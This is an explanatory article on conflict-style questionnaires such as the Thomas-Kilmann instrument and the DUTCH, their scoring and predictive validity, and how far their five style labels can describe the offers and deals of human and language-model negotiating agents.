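# Conflict-Style Questionnaires and the Negotiating Behaviour of AI Agents

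## The five conflict styles and the questionnaires behind them

A conflict-style questionnaire sorts people by how they handle disagreements. The best known, the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (TKI), has sorted managers and students into five styles for half a century: competing, collaborating, compromising, avoiding and accommodating. Researchers now apply the same labels to AI agents that negotiate, but it is an open question whether the labels describe how those agents behave or only how they describe themselves.

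### Two axes, five styles

Each label marks a position on a grid with two axes. Concern for self is how hard a person tries to satisfy their own concerns, and concern for other is how hard they try to satisfy the other side's. Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann, the management scholars who wrote the TKI, call these axes assertiveness and cooperativeness. *Developing a Forced-Choice Measure of Conflict-Handling Behavior* (Kilmann and Thomas, 1977) places competing as assertive and uncooperative, accommodating as unassertive and cooperative, collaborating as high on both axes, avoiding as low on both, and compromising in the middle.

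Suppose Ana leaves for work at six in the morning and wants quiet from nine at night, but her housemate Ben practises the trumpet from eight until ten. She competes if she threatens to complain to the landlord unless he stops at nine. She accommodates if she tells him to carry on and buys earplugs. She avoids the conflict if she says nothing and spends her evenings at a friend's, leaving the dispute unresolved. She compromises if she proposes that he stop at half past nine, so that each gives up half an hour. She collaborates if she asks why he plays at that time, learns that he needs two hours' practice but doesn't mind when, and agrees with him that he will practise in the mornings after she has left.

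Compromising and collaborating are easy to confuse because both are friendly and both end in a deal. In *Conflict Styles and Bargaining Styles*, Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes compromisers as splitting the difference between two positions, and collaborators as looking for the interests behind the positions and for trades across issues.

Negotiation researchers have terms for the parts of this story. An offer is a specific set of terms that one side proposes and the other can accept, such as half past nine. A concession is a new offer that is worth less to the person making it than their last one, as when Ana goes from nine o'clock to half past. The walk-away value, or reservation value, is the worst deal a negotiator should accept, and it depends on what they would have without a deal. If Ana could cheaply move to a quiet flat, she would have little reason to put up with ten o'clock.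 Joint value is the sum of what a deal is worth to both sides, and it is higher for morning practice than for half past nine.

The grid's two diagonals correspond to two of these ideas. One runs from competing through compromising to accommodating, and Kilmann's *The Distributive Dimension* describes it as the line along which one side's gain is the other's loss. The other runs from avoiding through compromising to collaborating, and it tracks how far the parties increase joint value, meaning what both of them get. In *Sternberg's Styles of Handling Interpersonal Conflict* (1990), Evert van de Vliert reanalysed data from a rival taxonomy by the psychologist Robert Sternberg and found the same two dimensions.

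There is some evidence that people perceive the two axes separately. Kilmann and Thomas summarise an experiment by Ruble and Thomas (1976), in which 150 people took part in a negotiation task, rated how much their opponent had used each of the five styles, and then described the opponent on adjective scales. Opponents rated highly cooperative seemed good rather than bad (a correlation of 0.61) but no more forceful than others. Opponents rated highly assertive seemed forceful (0.45) but neither better nor worse. The result concerns impressions of an opponent, and would hold even if those impressions matched the actual offers badly.

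### From the managerial grid to the DUTCH test

Robert Blake and Jane Mouton drew the original grid in *The Managerial Grid* (1964) as a map of management, with concern for production on one axis and concern for people on the other. Their test of conflict style had five statements, one for each style, and respondents picked the one that fitted them best or, in later uses, ranked all five. Kilmann writes in *A Brief History of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument* that the wording made collaborating the obvious ideal. Over 90% of managers ranked themselves highest on collaborating and lowest on avoiding, he reports, but their subordinates "experienced those same managers very differently."

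Psychologists call the tendency to give flattering answers social desirability bias. Thomas and Kilmann wrote the TKI, published in 1974, largely to reduce it. Afzalur Rahim's Rahim Organizational Conflict Inventory II (ROCI-II) followed in 1983. Rahim kept five styles, renamed some of them, and had respondents rate 28 statements on a five-point scale.

Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin gave the grid a different job in their book *Social Conflict* (1986). Earlier authors had used it mainly to classify. In Pruitt and Rubin's dual-concern model the two concerns are causes, and a negotiator's strategy follows from them: someone who cares a great deal about their own outcome and little about the other side's will contend, someone who cares about both will try to solve the problem, and so on round the grid. Anything that raises or lowers one of the concerns should therefore change the strategy. Carnegie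 Mellon University's *Conditions Influencing Strategic Choice During Conflict* (2014), a course handout on the model, lists several such conditions. Emphasis on possible losses seems to raise concern for self, fear of confrontation lowers it, and people who represent a group tend to have more of it than any individual member. The handout also covers conditions outside the two concerns, among them a good alternative to a deal, which makes contending more likely, and time pressure, which makes yielding more likely. On this theory a strategy belongs to the situation at least as much as to the person. (The support is mixed: in *A Test of the Motivations Underlying Choice of Conflict Strategies* (1999) the two concerns tracked competing and accommodating, but not the other three styles as the theory predicts.)

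Carsten De Dreu and colleagues then presented a revised Dutch Test for Conflict Handling (DUTCH) in *A theory-based measure of conflict management strategies in the workplace* (2001). By this point researchers had several sets of names for the same few ideas.

| Style | TKI | ROCI-II | Dual-concern model | DUTCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | competing | dominating | contending | forcing |
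| Collaborating | collaborating | integrating | problem solving | problem solving |
| Compromising | compromising | compromising | no separate strategy | compromising, in the longer version only |
| Avoiding | avoiding | avoiding | avoiding | avoiding |
| Accommodating | accommodating | obliging | yielding | yielding |

The row for compromising reflects a disagreement over whether it is a separate strategy. Pruitt and Rubin thought it was not, because a compromise comes about when two parties attempt problem solving half-heartedly or when both yield. The shape of the grid gives this view some support, since a moderate amount of both concerns is only a weaker form of what produces the other strategies. De Dreu and colleagues developed two versions of their questionnaire. The lean version has four strategies, and they tested it on 78 psychology students and 308 employees. The expanded version,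 which they gave to 2,403 professionals, adds compromising.

The case for treating compromising as a fifth style rests on behaviour. Texas A&M University's *Self-Assessment* (2024), a classroom copy of the DUTCH, describes a compromiser as someone who matches the other party's concessions, makes conditional promises or threats, and actively searches for middle ground. Someone who yields makes concessions without asking for anything back, and a problem solver shares information. An observer could in principle tell these patterns apart from a transcript, whatever the motives behind them.

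Compromising has also been the hardest style to measure. Kilmann and Thomas had 86 students take the TKI and three older tests twice, four weeks apart. On the older tests, the compromising score was the least stable of the five, with an average correlation of 0.29 between the two sittings. It was more stable on the TKI, at 0.66, but the TKI's compromising score correlated only weakly with those of the other tests. Researchers who label AI agents face the same problem, since an agent that proposes the midpoint may be classified as a compromiser or as a lazy problem solver, depending on the scheme.

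### How thirty choices become five scores

A respondent to the TKI reads 30 pairs of statements and picks the statement in each pair that better describes how they behave when their wishes differ from someone else's. One pair contrasts getting every concern into the open immediately with postponing the issue to think it over. The five styles can be paired in ten ways, and Kilmann and Thomas included each pairing three times, so every style appears in 12 pairs. A style's score is the number of times the respondent picks it, from 0 to 12, and the five scores always add up to 30.

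The table shows an invented respondent's choices. Each cell gives how many times out of three the respondent preferred the row's style to the column's.

| | Competing | Collaborating | Compromising | Avoiding | Accommodating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Collaborating | 2 | – | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Compromising | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Avoiding | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 3 |
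| Accommodating | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 6 |

Psychologists call scores of this kind ipsative. Because the total is the same for everyone, the scores only show how a respondent's styles rank against each other. A person with 12 on competing has turned down three statements for each of the other styles, so none of their other scores can exceed 9. Two people with identical profiles may still differ widely in how often they fight, if one has a dispute every day and the other has one a year. Kilmann and Thomas accepted this because they wanted to measure the relative frequency of the styles, on the theory that the five are mutually exclusive and together cover everything a person can do in a conflict.

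The fixed total also dictates how the scores correlate. Suppose a thousand people take the test. Since the five scores add up to 30 for each of them, the sum does not vary at all, and its variance is zero. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus twice the covariance of every pair of parts, and five scores make ten pairs. If all five scores have the same variance *v*, and the average correlation between two scores is *r*, then

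5*v* + 20*rv* = 0, and so *r* = −0.25.

Kilmann and Thomas give the general rule that the average correlation between *n* scales is −1/(*n* − 1), or −0.25 for the TKI. They do not mention that the rule assumes equal variances. When the variances differ, the average correlation can differ from −0.25, although the average covariance is still exactly minus a quarter of the average variance.

None of this depends on what the respondents are like. If a thousand people tossed a coin for every pair, each score would have a variance of 3, any two scores would have a covariance of −0.75, and the correlation would again be −0.25. A researcher therefore learns little from a negative correlation between competing and accommodating on the TKI unless it is well below −0.25.

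Because of the same constraint, the covariances of the five scores with any quantity measured outside the test, such as the money each person wins in a bargaining game, must add up to zero. If competing goes with higher winnings, at least one other style must go with lower winnings, even if that style does nothing to reduce them.

In exchange, Kilmann and Thomas got some protection against flattering answers. They wrote 50 statements, had 33 graduate students rate how socially desirable each one sounded, and paired statements with nearly identical ratings. They then tried the pairs on 35 professionals and rewrote the seven on which the answers departed significantly from an even split. Social desirability accounted for over 90% of the variance in the five styles' average scores on the three older tests, compared with about 17% on the TKI. That comparison rests on only five averages per test,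 but the gap is large, and a comparison of individual statements showed a similar gap.

The protection works for group averages but much less well for individuals. People who described themselves favourably on general personality scales still scored higher on collaborating on all four tests, including the TKI. When Kilmann and Thomas wrote the items, they found it hardest to make collaborating sound less attractive and avoiding sound more attractive, and they suspected that sensitive respondents could still tell the two apart.

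The TKI's publisher then compares each raw score with those of a norm sample and calls it high if it falls in the top quarter. The first sample consisted of 339 managers, and a sample of 8,000 people that mirrors the US workforce replaced it in 2007. Kilmann reports that the norms hardly changed, though a 9 on compromising, which used to count as high, now counts as medium. Because raw scores only compare a respondent's use of one style with their use of the others, a person can be high on competing by the norms and still have picked collaborating more often. A researcher who assigns a single label to a respondent, human or otherwise, therefore has to choose between the highest raw score and the highest score against the norms, which can give different labels.

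The DUTCH and the ROCI-II use ratings, so their scores have no fixed total. A respondent to the expanded DUTCH rates 20 statements, four for each style, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("almost always"), which gives each style between 4 and 20 points. Someone who answers 5 to every statement scores high on all five styles, including both forcing and yielding. The cut-offs in the Texas A&M copy vary by style, so 15 points count as high for forcing but only medium for problem solving. This fits the old pattern of people readily crediting themselves with the more respectable styles.

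Kilmann and Thomas thought that ratings were distorted by how much conflict a person has in their life and by how the person uses a scale, since some people circle 4s and 5s whatever the statement. In two older tests that allowed all five scores to rise together, the average correlations between styles were 0.12 and 0.06, where a fixed total would have produced −0.25. In a study by Burke (1970), 74 people rated their dealings with their supervisors on items from one of those tests, and the average correlation was +0.25. But ratings can show a respondent changing on one style while the others stay the same, which matters a good deal for testing AI systems. They also tend to have higher internal consistency, meaning that items for the same style agree more with one another. *Measuring Conflict Management Styles* found this when 133 business students rated themselves and their teammates on both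 the TKI and the ROCI-II, and the ROCI-II was the more consistent of the two.

### Behaviour, habit or intention

Kilmann and Thomas speak of "conflict-handling behavior", and their respondents describe what they do. But the two axes are defined by what a person is *attempting* to satisfy, and many of the items also describe attempts. Examples are "I try to find a compromise solution", from UNLV's *Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (Variant)*, a classroom version of the test, and "I do everything to win", from the DUTCH. Someone can honestly endorse either statement and then sign a terrible deal. Read literally, such items report intentions, which affect a person's offers only if the person has the skill and opportunity to act on them.

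A conflict style is most commonly understood as a habit. Kilmann writes that people "habitually use one mode more than another", and that this is what the TKI measures. The UNLV statements often use words like "usually" and "sometimes". According to the Program on Negotiation, G. Richard Shell, a Wharton professor whose bargaining questionnaire has the same five styles, holds that a person's natural style stays fairly stable over time, though most people lean towards several styles at once.

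There are good reasons to doubt that the habit is strong. Kelly (2020), in *Conflict Style is not a Label*, examined 11,821 people who had taken the TKI at least twice, and found that changes of style were related to age, education and the time between the two tests. He concludes that a style may be closer to a state than to a trait. The other party matters as well. Graduate students who answered the TKI about their conflicts with teachers scored lower on competing and collaborating, and higher on avoiding and accommodating, than a separate group of graduate students who answered about people in general. Saylor Academy's *Types of Conflict Management Styles*, a textbook chapter, describes a union negotiator who competes over wages and accommodates or collaborates over plant safety, perhaps in the same meeting. Even Kilmann, who co-wrote the TKI, now estimates that individual preference accounts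 for at most about 20% of conflict behaviour, and attributes the rest to the organisation around the person, though he does not derive the figure.

Each reading assumes a person with a past and something at stake, and a language-model agent has neither in the ordinary sense. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives; further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. The software feeds in the instructions and the conversation so far, the model generates a message or a command (to submit an offer, for example), and the software carries that out and adds the other side's reply. The instructions for a negotiating agent usually state its role, what each issue is worth to it and its walk-away value. Sometimes they also assign a style, such as being a tough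 competitor. The instructions are part of the input text and don't alter the trained model, so the same model can bargain for the opposite side a minute later if given different instructions. Its concern for self, in Pruitt and Rubin's sense, therefore comes largely from what a researcher wrote, on top of any leanings left by training. When the same model fills in the TKI, it generates its answers the same way, with no remembered disputes to draw on unless the software has supplied some.

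## What each style should look like in offers and deals

To check a style label against behaviour, a researcher must first know what a negotiator with that style would offer and accept. In a small example, two people, A and B, have to divide four packages of food and four of firewood. Each package of food is worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, and each package of firewood is worth 1 point to A and 3 to B. If they can't agree, each gets 4 points, which is their walk-away value. The packages can't be split, so there are 25 possible divisions.

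Suppose that B goes along with any deal worth at least 4 points. The result then depends on A's style.

| A's style | A keeps | A's points | B's points | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 4 food, 2 firewood | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Collaborating | 4 food | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Compromising | 2 food, 2 firewood | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Avoiding | no deal | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Accommodating | 2 food | 6 | 14 | 20 |

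A competing A would like all eight packages, but B would then do better by walking away. The best division for A that B should still accept is 14 points to 6, since one more package of firewood for A would leave B with 3 points, less than it would get by walking away. If A is accommodating, the roles are reversed.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) scores a deal by dividing its joint value by the highest joint value possible. On that score, collaborating gets 1, competing and accommodating get 0.83, and compromising gets 0.67. Competing scores higher than compromising because a competing A ends up with the food, which A values more. A study that reported only joint value would therefore make a tough bargainer look more cooperative than someone who halves everything.

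### Concern as a pair of weights

The simplest way to put the dual-concern model into numbers is to give A's own points a weight *a* and B's points a weight *b*, and to suppose that A wants the deal with the highest value of

*a* × (A's points) + *b* × (B's points).

If A keeps *f* packages of food and *w* of firewood, A gets 3*f* + *w* points and B gets 16 − *f* − 3*w*. The weighted sum is then

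16*b* + (3*a* − *b*)*f* + (*a* − 3*b*)*w*.

Each package of food that A keeps therefore changes the sum by 3*a* − *b*, and each package of firewood changes it by *a* − 3*b*. If *a* is more than three times *b*, both amounts are positive, and A tries to keep everything until B's walk-away value sets the limit at 14 to 6. If *a* is less than a third of *b*, both are negative, and A gives packages away down to 6 to 14. In between, A keeps all the food and none of the firewood, and the result is 12 to 12, so someone who cares twice as much about their own points as about B's makes the same choice as someone who cares twice as much about B's.

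Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects which deal A chooses, because doubling both weights doubles the value of every deal and leaves their order unchanged. With both weights at 5, the 12 to 12 deal scores 120 and the 8 to 8 deal scores 80. With both at 0.1, they score 2.4 and 1.6. No positive weights can make A prefer 8 to 8, because 12 to 12 gives each side four more points.

This is a problem for the grid of styles. Avoiding, compromising and collaborating all lie on the diagonal where the two concerns are equal, so the ratio is 1 and 12 to 12 has the highest weighted sum for each of them, unless both weights are zero, in which case all deals tie. A person who cares only slightly about both sides still prefers more for both to less for both, so something besides the two concerns has to explain why anyone would settle for 8 to 8 or 4 to 4.

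One candidate is effort. Suppose that both weights equal *k*, that finding out B's priorities and working out the trade takes A 10 units of effort, that proposing an even split takes 2, and that leaving takes none. After subtracting effort, collaborating is worth 24*k* − 10, compromising 16*k* − 2 and avoiding 8*k*. A will avoid when *k* is below 0.25, compromise between 0.25 and 1, and collaborate above 1, which is the order of the styles along the diagonal. This also fits Pruitt and Rubin's view of compromise as half-hearted problem solving. But A will compromise only if the even split takes less than half as much effort as the search. If it took 6 units, A would go straight from avoiding to collaborating as *k* rose.

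Another candidate is an aspiration level, a target that a negotiator is content to reach. If A and B each want 8 points, the even split satisfies both and they can stop looking. If each holds out for 11, only one of the 25 divisions satisfies both, and it gives each of them 12. If each is content with 4, they have no reason to negotiate.

Or A may follow a rule of thumb, such as halving every item, which requires no knowledge of what B wants. Albayaydh and Zhao ask whether agents built on language models fall back on such even splits when better trades exist. The rule needs to be stated exactly, because halving the goods and splitting the difference between two positions can lead to different deals. If A opens by asking for the 14-to-6 division and B opens by offering A the 6-to-14 one, the midpoint gives A three packages of food and one of firewood, a deal worth 10 to each side.

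An experimenter could separate these explanations by printing everybody's points in the instructions, which removes most of the effort of searching. A negotiator who was halving to save effort should then move to 12 to 12, while one who follows a rule will probably keep halving.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists measure something very close to the ratio of the two weights without any negotiation at all. They call it social value orientation, and the usual method is to have people choose between ways of dividing money or points with a stranger. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a version with six sliders. On one of them the respondent picks a point between 100 for themselves with 50 for the other person and 50 for themselves with 100 for the other. The score is an angle:

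angle = arctan [(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)].

If the possible divisions formed a full circle around the point 50–50, someone maximising *a* × own points + *b* × the other's points would choose the point in the direction (*a*, *b*) from the centre. The tangent of their angle would be *b*/*a*, so an angle of 45 degrees would mean equal weights. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) make this conversion for a respondent at 22.8 degrees, who weights the other person's payoff 0.42 times as heavily as their own.

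In the food-and-firewood task, the 12-to-12 deal is best for anyone whose social value orientation is between 18.4 and 71.6 degrees. Murphy and colleagues class people between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees as prosocial, so all prosocial people should collaborate. They class people between −12.04 and 22.45 degrees as individualists, and most of these should compete because they fall below 18.4 degrees.

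The conversion gives the wrong style for very generous people. Because the six sliders cover only part of the circle, a respondent who gives the other person as much as possible every time scores 61.39 degrees, although their true ratio would put them at 90. That score predicts collaborating, but such a person would accommodate.

Two other motives complicate the match between angles and styles. In this literature a "competitive" person wants to be as far ahead of the other as possible, which goes beyond what the style of competing requires. An A who is indifferent to B's points will aim for 14 to 6. An A who wants the largest gap will find 12 to 4 just as good, since the gap is also 8 points. At the cooperative end, a person may want the highest total or the most equal division, and Murphy and colleagues added nine sliders to tell these apart. The two goals can't be told apart in the original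 example, because 12 to 12 meets both. If firewood were worth 5 points to B instead of 3, the highest total would come from 12 to 20, while the best equal division would be 11 to 11. A person who insisted on equality would give up one point, and B would lose nine. Someone who saw only the points might well call that deal a compromise, though the motive was fairness and the effort may have been considerable.

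The angle is a stable measure. Of 46 people who used the sliders twice, a week apart, 89% stayed in the same category. It predicts behaviour less well. Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated, and the angle correlated only 0.24 with cooperation. A single yes-or-no choice is noisy, but the result suggests that even a careful measure of concern leaves most of a person's behaviour unexplained. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, have since written such angles into the instructions of language-model agents that play a survival game set on Mars.

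### When both sides want the same things

Now suppose every package of food or firewood is worth 2 points to each of A and B. Every deal then has a joint value of 16. Halving each item gives each side 8 points, and so does giving A all the food and B all the firewood. A collaborator who asked about B's needs and looked hard for a trade therefore scores the same as a compromiser who immediately halved everything, and no analysis of the deal can distinguish them. Their messages might, but the researcher would then be labelling talk again. Haggling over a single price has the same structure, since one side's gain is always the other's loss.

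Competing and accommodating are still visible, at 12 to 4 and 4 to 12. But each package that A keeps now changes the weighted sum by 2*a* − 2*b*, so A wants everything as soon as *a* exceeds *b*. A person with an angle of 30 degrees will therefore collaborate in the original task and compete in this one, with the same concern for B in both. Competing in the second task thus reflects the task as much as the person's style.

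Another weakness of the final deal as evidence is that it depends on both parties. If A and B each hold out for 14 points, they will fail to agree and get 4 each, which is also what an avoider gets. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the offers made during the negotiation.

### Categories built from offers alone

Computer scientists who write negotiating programs have described strategies by their offers since the 1990s, mostly without reference to conflict styles. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, modelled software agents that buy and sell services from one another, using British Telecom's procedure for quoting prices to customers as their case. In their time-dependent tactics, an agent's demand falls from its opening value to its walk-away value as the deadline approaches. With *t* for the time elapsed and *T* for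 the deadline, a common form is

demand = opening − (opening − walk-away) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*).

The parameter *β* sets the shape of the curve. If A opens at 16 points and has a walk-away value of 4, A's demands are as follows.

| *β* | Start | Halfway | After 90% of the time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 4 |

Negotiation researchers call a strategy with *β* below 1 "Boulware" and one with *β* above 1 a "conceder". Faratin and colleagues also describe tactics that respond to dwindling resources, and imitative tactics, which copy the size of the opponent's earlier concessions. An agent can mix them. If its time-based tactic gives a demand of 10 and its imitative tactic gives 14, an agent that gives the time-based tactic three times the weight will demand 11.

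These tactics set a value for each issue separately, so an agent can compromise because of how its formula works, whatever its designer meant it to care about. Suppose A concedes on food and firewood at the same pace. It first asks for four of each, then three of each (worth 12 to 4), then two of each. If B does the same from the other side, they meet at 8 to 8, and neither ever proposes the 12-to-12 trade. A would reach that trade only if its designer gave firewood a higher *β* than food.

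Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, went on to classify whole agents by what they give up. They scale each side's payoffs so that its best possible deal is worth 1. An agent's concession rate is then

(1 − the lowest value it demanded) / (1 − the value to it of the opponent's ideal deal),

and cannot go above 1. In the original food-and-firewood task, B's ideal deal leaves A with nothing, so an A who never asks for less than 12 of the 16 points has a concession rate of 0.25. The rate is 0 for an agent that never moves.

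Baarslag and colleagues tested 13 agents, including all seven entrants to a 2010 competition for negotiating programs. Each agent negotiated against two simple opponents, one that never conceded (the Hardliner) and one that lowered its demands at a constant rate. The two scenarios were a purchase of bicycle parts and a treaty on tobacco control, with a three-minute limit. Combining each agent's concession rates against the two opponents gave four classes.

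| Class | Against the conceding opponent | Against the Hardliner | Example, with its two concession rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder | gives way | gives way | Conceder Linear: 0.43, 1.00 |
| Competitor | holds firm | holds firm | Agent K: 0.12, 0.18 |
| Matcher | gives way | holds firm | Simple Nice Tit for Tat: 0.42, 0.01 |
| Inverter | holds firm | gives way | Yushu: 0.11, 0.95 |

Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their classes are arbitrary. An agent's class is also weak evidence of the mechanism behind its behaviour. The Boulware agent (*β* = 0.2) follows a formula that takes no account of the opponent, yet they class it as an inverter, as if it exploited weak opponents and gave in to strong ones. Its concession rates were 0.14 against the conceding opponent and 1.00 against the Hardliner. The conceding opponent presumably offered acceptable terms before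 the agent's demands had fallen far, whereas the Hardliner kept it negotiating until the deadline.

Of the five conflict styles, competing has the clearest counterpart, which is the competitor. The top four programs in the 2010 competition all conceded very little to the conceding opponent, at rates of 0.02 to 0.20, but not all of them held firm against the Hardliner.

The accommodating style corresponds to the conceder, but the concession rate measures how much an agent gave up, not whether the other side gained. Baarslag and colleagues had to class a program that makes random offers as a conceder because its concession rates were 0.97 and 1.00. In the food-and-firewood task, if A asks for all the firewood and leaves B all the food, A drops from 16 points to 4, and B also gets 4.

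A matcher resembles the compromising style, at least as the DUTCH questionnaire describes it, because it matches the other side's concessions. Against someone who never concedes, however, a matcher doesn't concede either, so its offers look like a competitor's. There is no separate class for a negotiator who proposes the midpoint straight away, without waiting for a concession to match.

Collaborating has no counterpart among the four. An A who demands 12 points can ask for all the food, which leaves B with 12, or for three packages of each good, which leaves B with 4. The concession rate is the same for both offers. The collaborator stands out by how it chooses among offers that are worth the same to itself. The agents in *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016) look through the offers that meet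 their current demand and favour those closest to the opponent's last offer. *A Classification of Bargaining Steps and their Impact on Negotiation Outcomes* (Filzmoser and Vetschera, 2008) classifies each step by how it changes the individual issues. One type of step is log-rolling, or giving way on one issue in return for a gain on another, which is how A and B would reach 12 points each. The paper found that, in records from an online negotiation system, log-rolling had a strong positive effect on outcomes, while hard tactics such as insistence had a negative one.

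Avoiding is also missing, because a failure to agree in the tournament was worth nothing to either side. An agent therefore never gained by leaving. An agent that made one maximal bid and then stopped bidding would have a concession rate of 0 and count as a competitor.

Inverters have no matching style. An inverter competes with one opponent and accommodates another, so a single label will be wrong about half of its negotiations. Payoffs depend just as heavily on the opponent. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues had teams of three agents negotiate a group booking with a hotel, which was played by programs of known class. A team that conceded very late, and only when all its members agreed, earned an average of 0.97 out of 1 against a conceder, 0.72 against a matcher and 0.16 against the toughest competitor. The 0.97 is the kind of payoff expected from successful competing, but the team's strategy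 alone could not have predicted it. When the same kind of team conceded sooner to the conceder, its own average fell from 0.97 to 0.68, but the product of everyone's payoffs, including the hotel's, rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

### What a task must contain

Baarslag and colleagues contrast their scheme with Thomas's five modes, which describe intentions. A researcher who wants to see those modes in behaviour can still borrow their method of fixing the opponent in advance and add the features their tournament lacked. One is a set of issues that the two sides value differently, because otherwise collaborating and compromising give the same deal. Another is an outside option with some value. The researcher must also know the payoffs, usually for both sides, to tell whether a better deal was available.

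The researcher decides separately whether the negotiators know each other's payoffs. If A doesn't know what B wants, a result of 8 to 8 may reflect ignorance, and the researcher has to check whether A asked. If A knows both sides' payoffs, the trade is obvious, and failing to propose it is stronger evidence of A's style.

| Style | Observable sign | Issues valued differently? | A way to leave? | Payoffs the researcher must know |
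|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | Concedes little, even to an opponent who concedes; ends near 14 to 6 | No | No | The agent's own |
| Collaborating | Gives up what it values less for what it values more; ends near 12 to 12 | Yes | No | Both sides' |
| Compromising | Proposes midpoints or matches concessions, and leaves a better trade unused; ends near 8 to 8 | Yes | No | Both sides' |
| Avoiding | Leaves, stalls or makes no offers although a deal better than 4 to 4 is available | No | Yes | Both sides' |
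| Accommodating | Concedes without a return, and the other side gains by it; ends near 6 to 14 | No | No | Both sides' |

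## How well the questionnaires predict what people do

Researchers have some evidence on whether people's questionnaire scores match their behaviour, because they can also observe people in conflicts. Kilmann and Thomas had little such evidence in 1977. They called their support for a link tentative and recommended studies that measured behaviour and outcomes independently of the test. Later results also matter for AI agents, because if a questionnaire poorly predicts the behaviour of the people it was designed for, there is little reason to trust its labels for an AI agent.

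Psychologists call the accuracy of such forecasts predictive validity and usually express it as a correlation, *r*. If a test score and the behaviour both follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average on the test will also be above average in the behaviour with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

A correlation (*r*) between questionnaire scores and behaviour can be converted into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score also shows more of the behaviour. If both measures are normally distributed, that chance is 50% when *r* is 0, 58% when it is 0.26, and 67% when it is 0.5. A correlation of 0.26 is a realistic standard. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in six economic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Across 8 broad and 43 narrow traits, the average correlations with prosocial behaviour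 ran from −0.18 to 0.26. A conflict questionnaire that reached 0.3 would therefore be doing well.

### How steady the scores are

A score that changes from month to month for no reason can't predict much else. Thomas and Kilmann (1978) report how closely 76 students' scores agreed between two sittings. For the TKI, the correlations ranged from 0.61 for competing to 0.68 for avoiding and averaged 0.64. The three older tests averaged 0.39, 0.50 and 0.55.

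An average test-retest correlation of 0.64 is respectable for studying groups, but individual scores can still shift noticeably between sittings. Suppose the scores on each style have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so that about two thirds of people fall within 2.5 points of the average. The change in a person's score between sittings then has a standard deviation of 2.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.64)), or about 2.1 points. Someone who picks collaborating nine times and compromising eight times in March could easily pick compromising more often in April, which would change their label. Most people never find out because they don't retake the test. In the data that Kelly used, fewer than 14% of more than 87,000 people had taken it twice.

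The items for a single style also correlate only moderately with one another. The usual measure of this is a coefficient called alpha, and psychologists commonly want it to be at least 0.7. Kilmann and Thomas found an average alpha of 0.60 for the TKI, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 for two of the older tests. Accommodating had the lowest alpha of the TKI's styles.

With a reliability of 0.64, a test's scores can still correlate at up to √0.64 = 0.8 with perfectly measured behaviour. If the TKI's correlation with behaviour is much lower than that, noise in its scores is only part of the reason.

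Another part of the explanation may be that the tests define the styles differently. Even after correcting for noise, Kilmann and Thomas found considerable agreement between the TKI and the older tests only on competing. Agreement on the other four styles was modest, and they concluded that the tests were measuring somewhat different things under the same names. *Measuring Conflict Management Styles* likewise found moderately low agreement between the TKI and the ROCI-II, so one test may class someone as an accommodator when the other does not.

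Rahim designed the ROCI-II to measure five independent styles. Researchers can check whether it does with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many answers. According to *The structure of conflict styles* (Filsecker, Abs and Roczen, 2020), studies that did so have had mixed results. The evidence for the grid is somewhat better. Van de Vliert found its two diagonals in Sternberg's data, and in a second experiment by Ruble and Thomas, 65 people gave their impressions of someone who handled a hypothetical conflict in each of the five ways. The average impressions fell roughly where the grid would put them. But people can agree on where the styles belong on the grid even if no individual sticks to one style.

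### Scores against behaviour

In *Predictive Validity of the MODE Conflict Instrument*, Kabanoff (1987) ran the kind of test that Kilmann and Thomas had asked for. Sixty-three MBA students completed the TKI and several personality measures. A year later, raters judged how much each student had used each of the five styles during that year. The TKI scores had little association with the ratings. Several personality measures did correlate with the ratings, so the ratings can't have been pure noise.

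Kilmann estimates that individual preference accounts for at most about 20% of conflict behaviour. If he is right, a perfect measure of preference would correlate at most √0.20, or 0.45, with behaviour, and a measure with the TKI's reliability would reach about 0.36. In Kabanoff's sample of 63 people, a correlation had to be about 0.25 to be statistically significant. The study therefore had roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.36, but only a one-in-three chance of detecting one of 0.2. Errors by the raters would lower both chances. The result is good evidence against a strong link, but the study could easily have missed a weak one.

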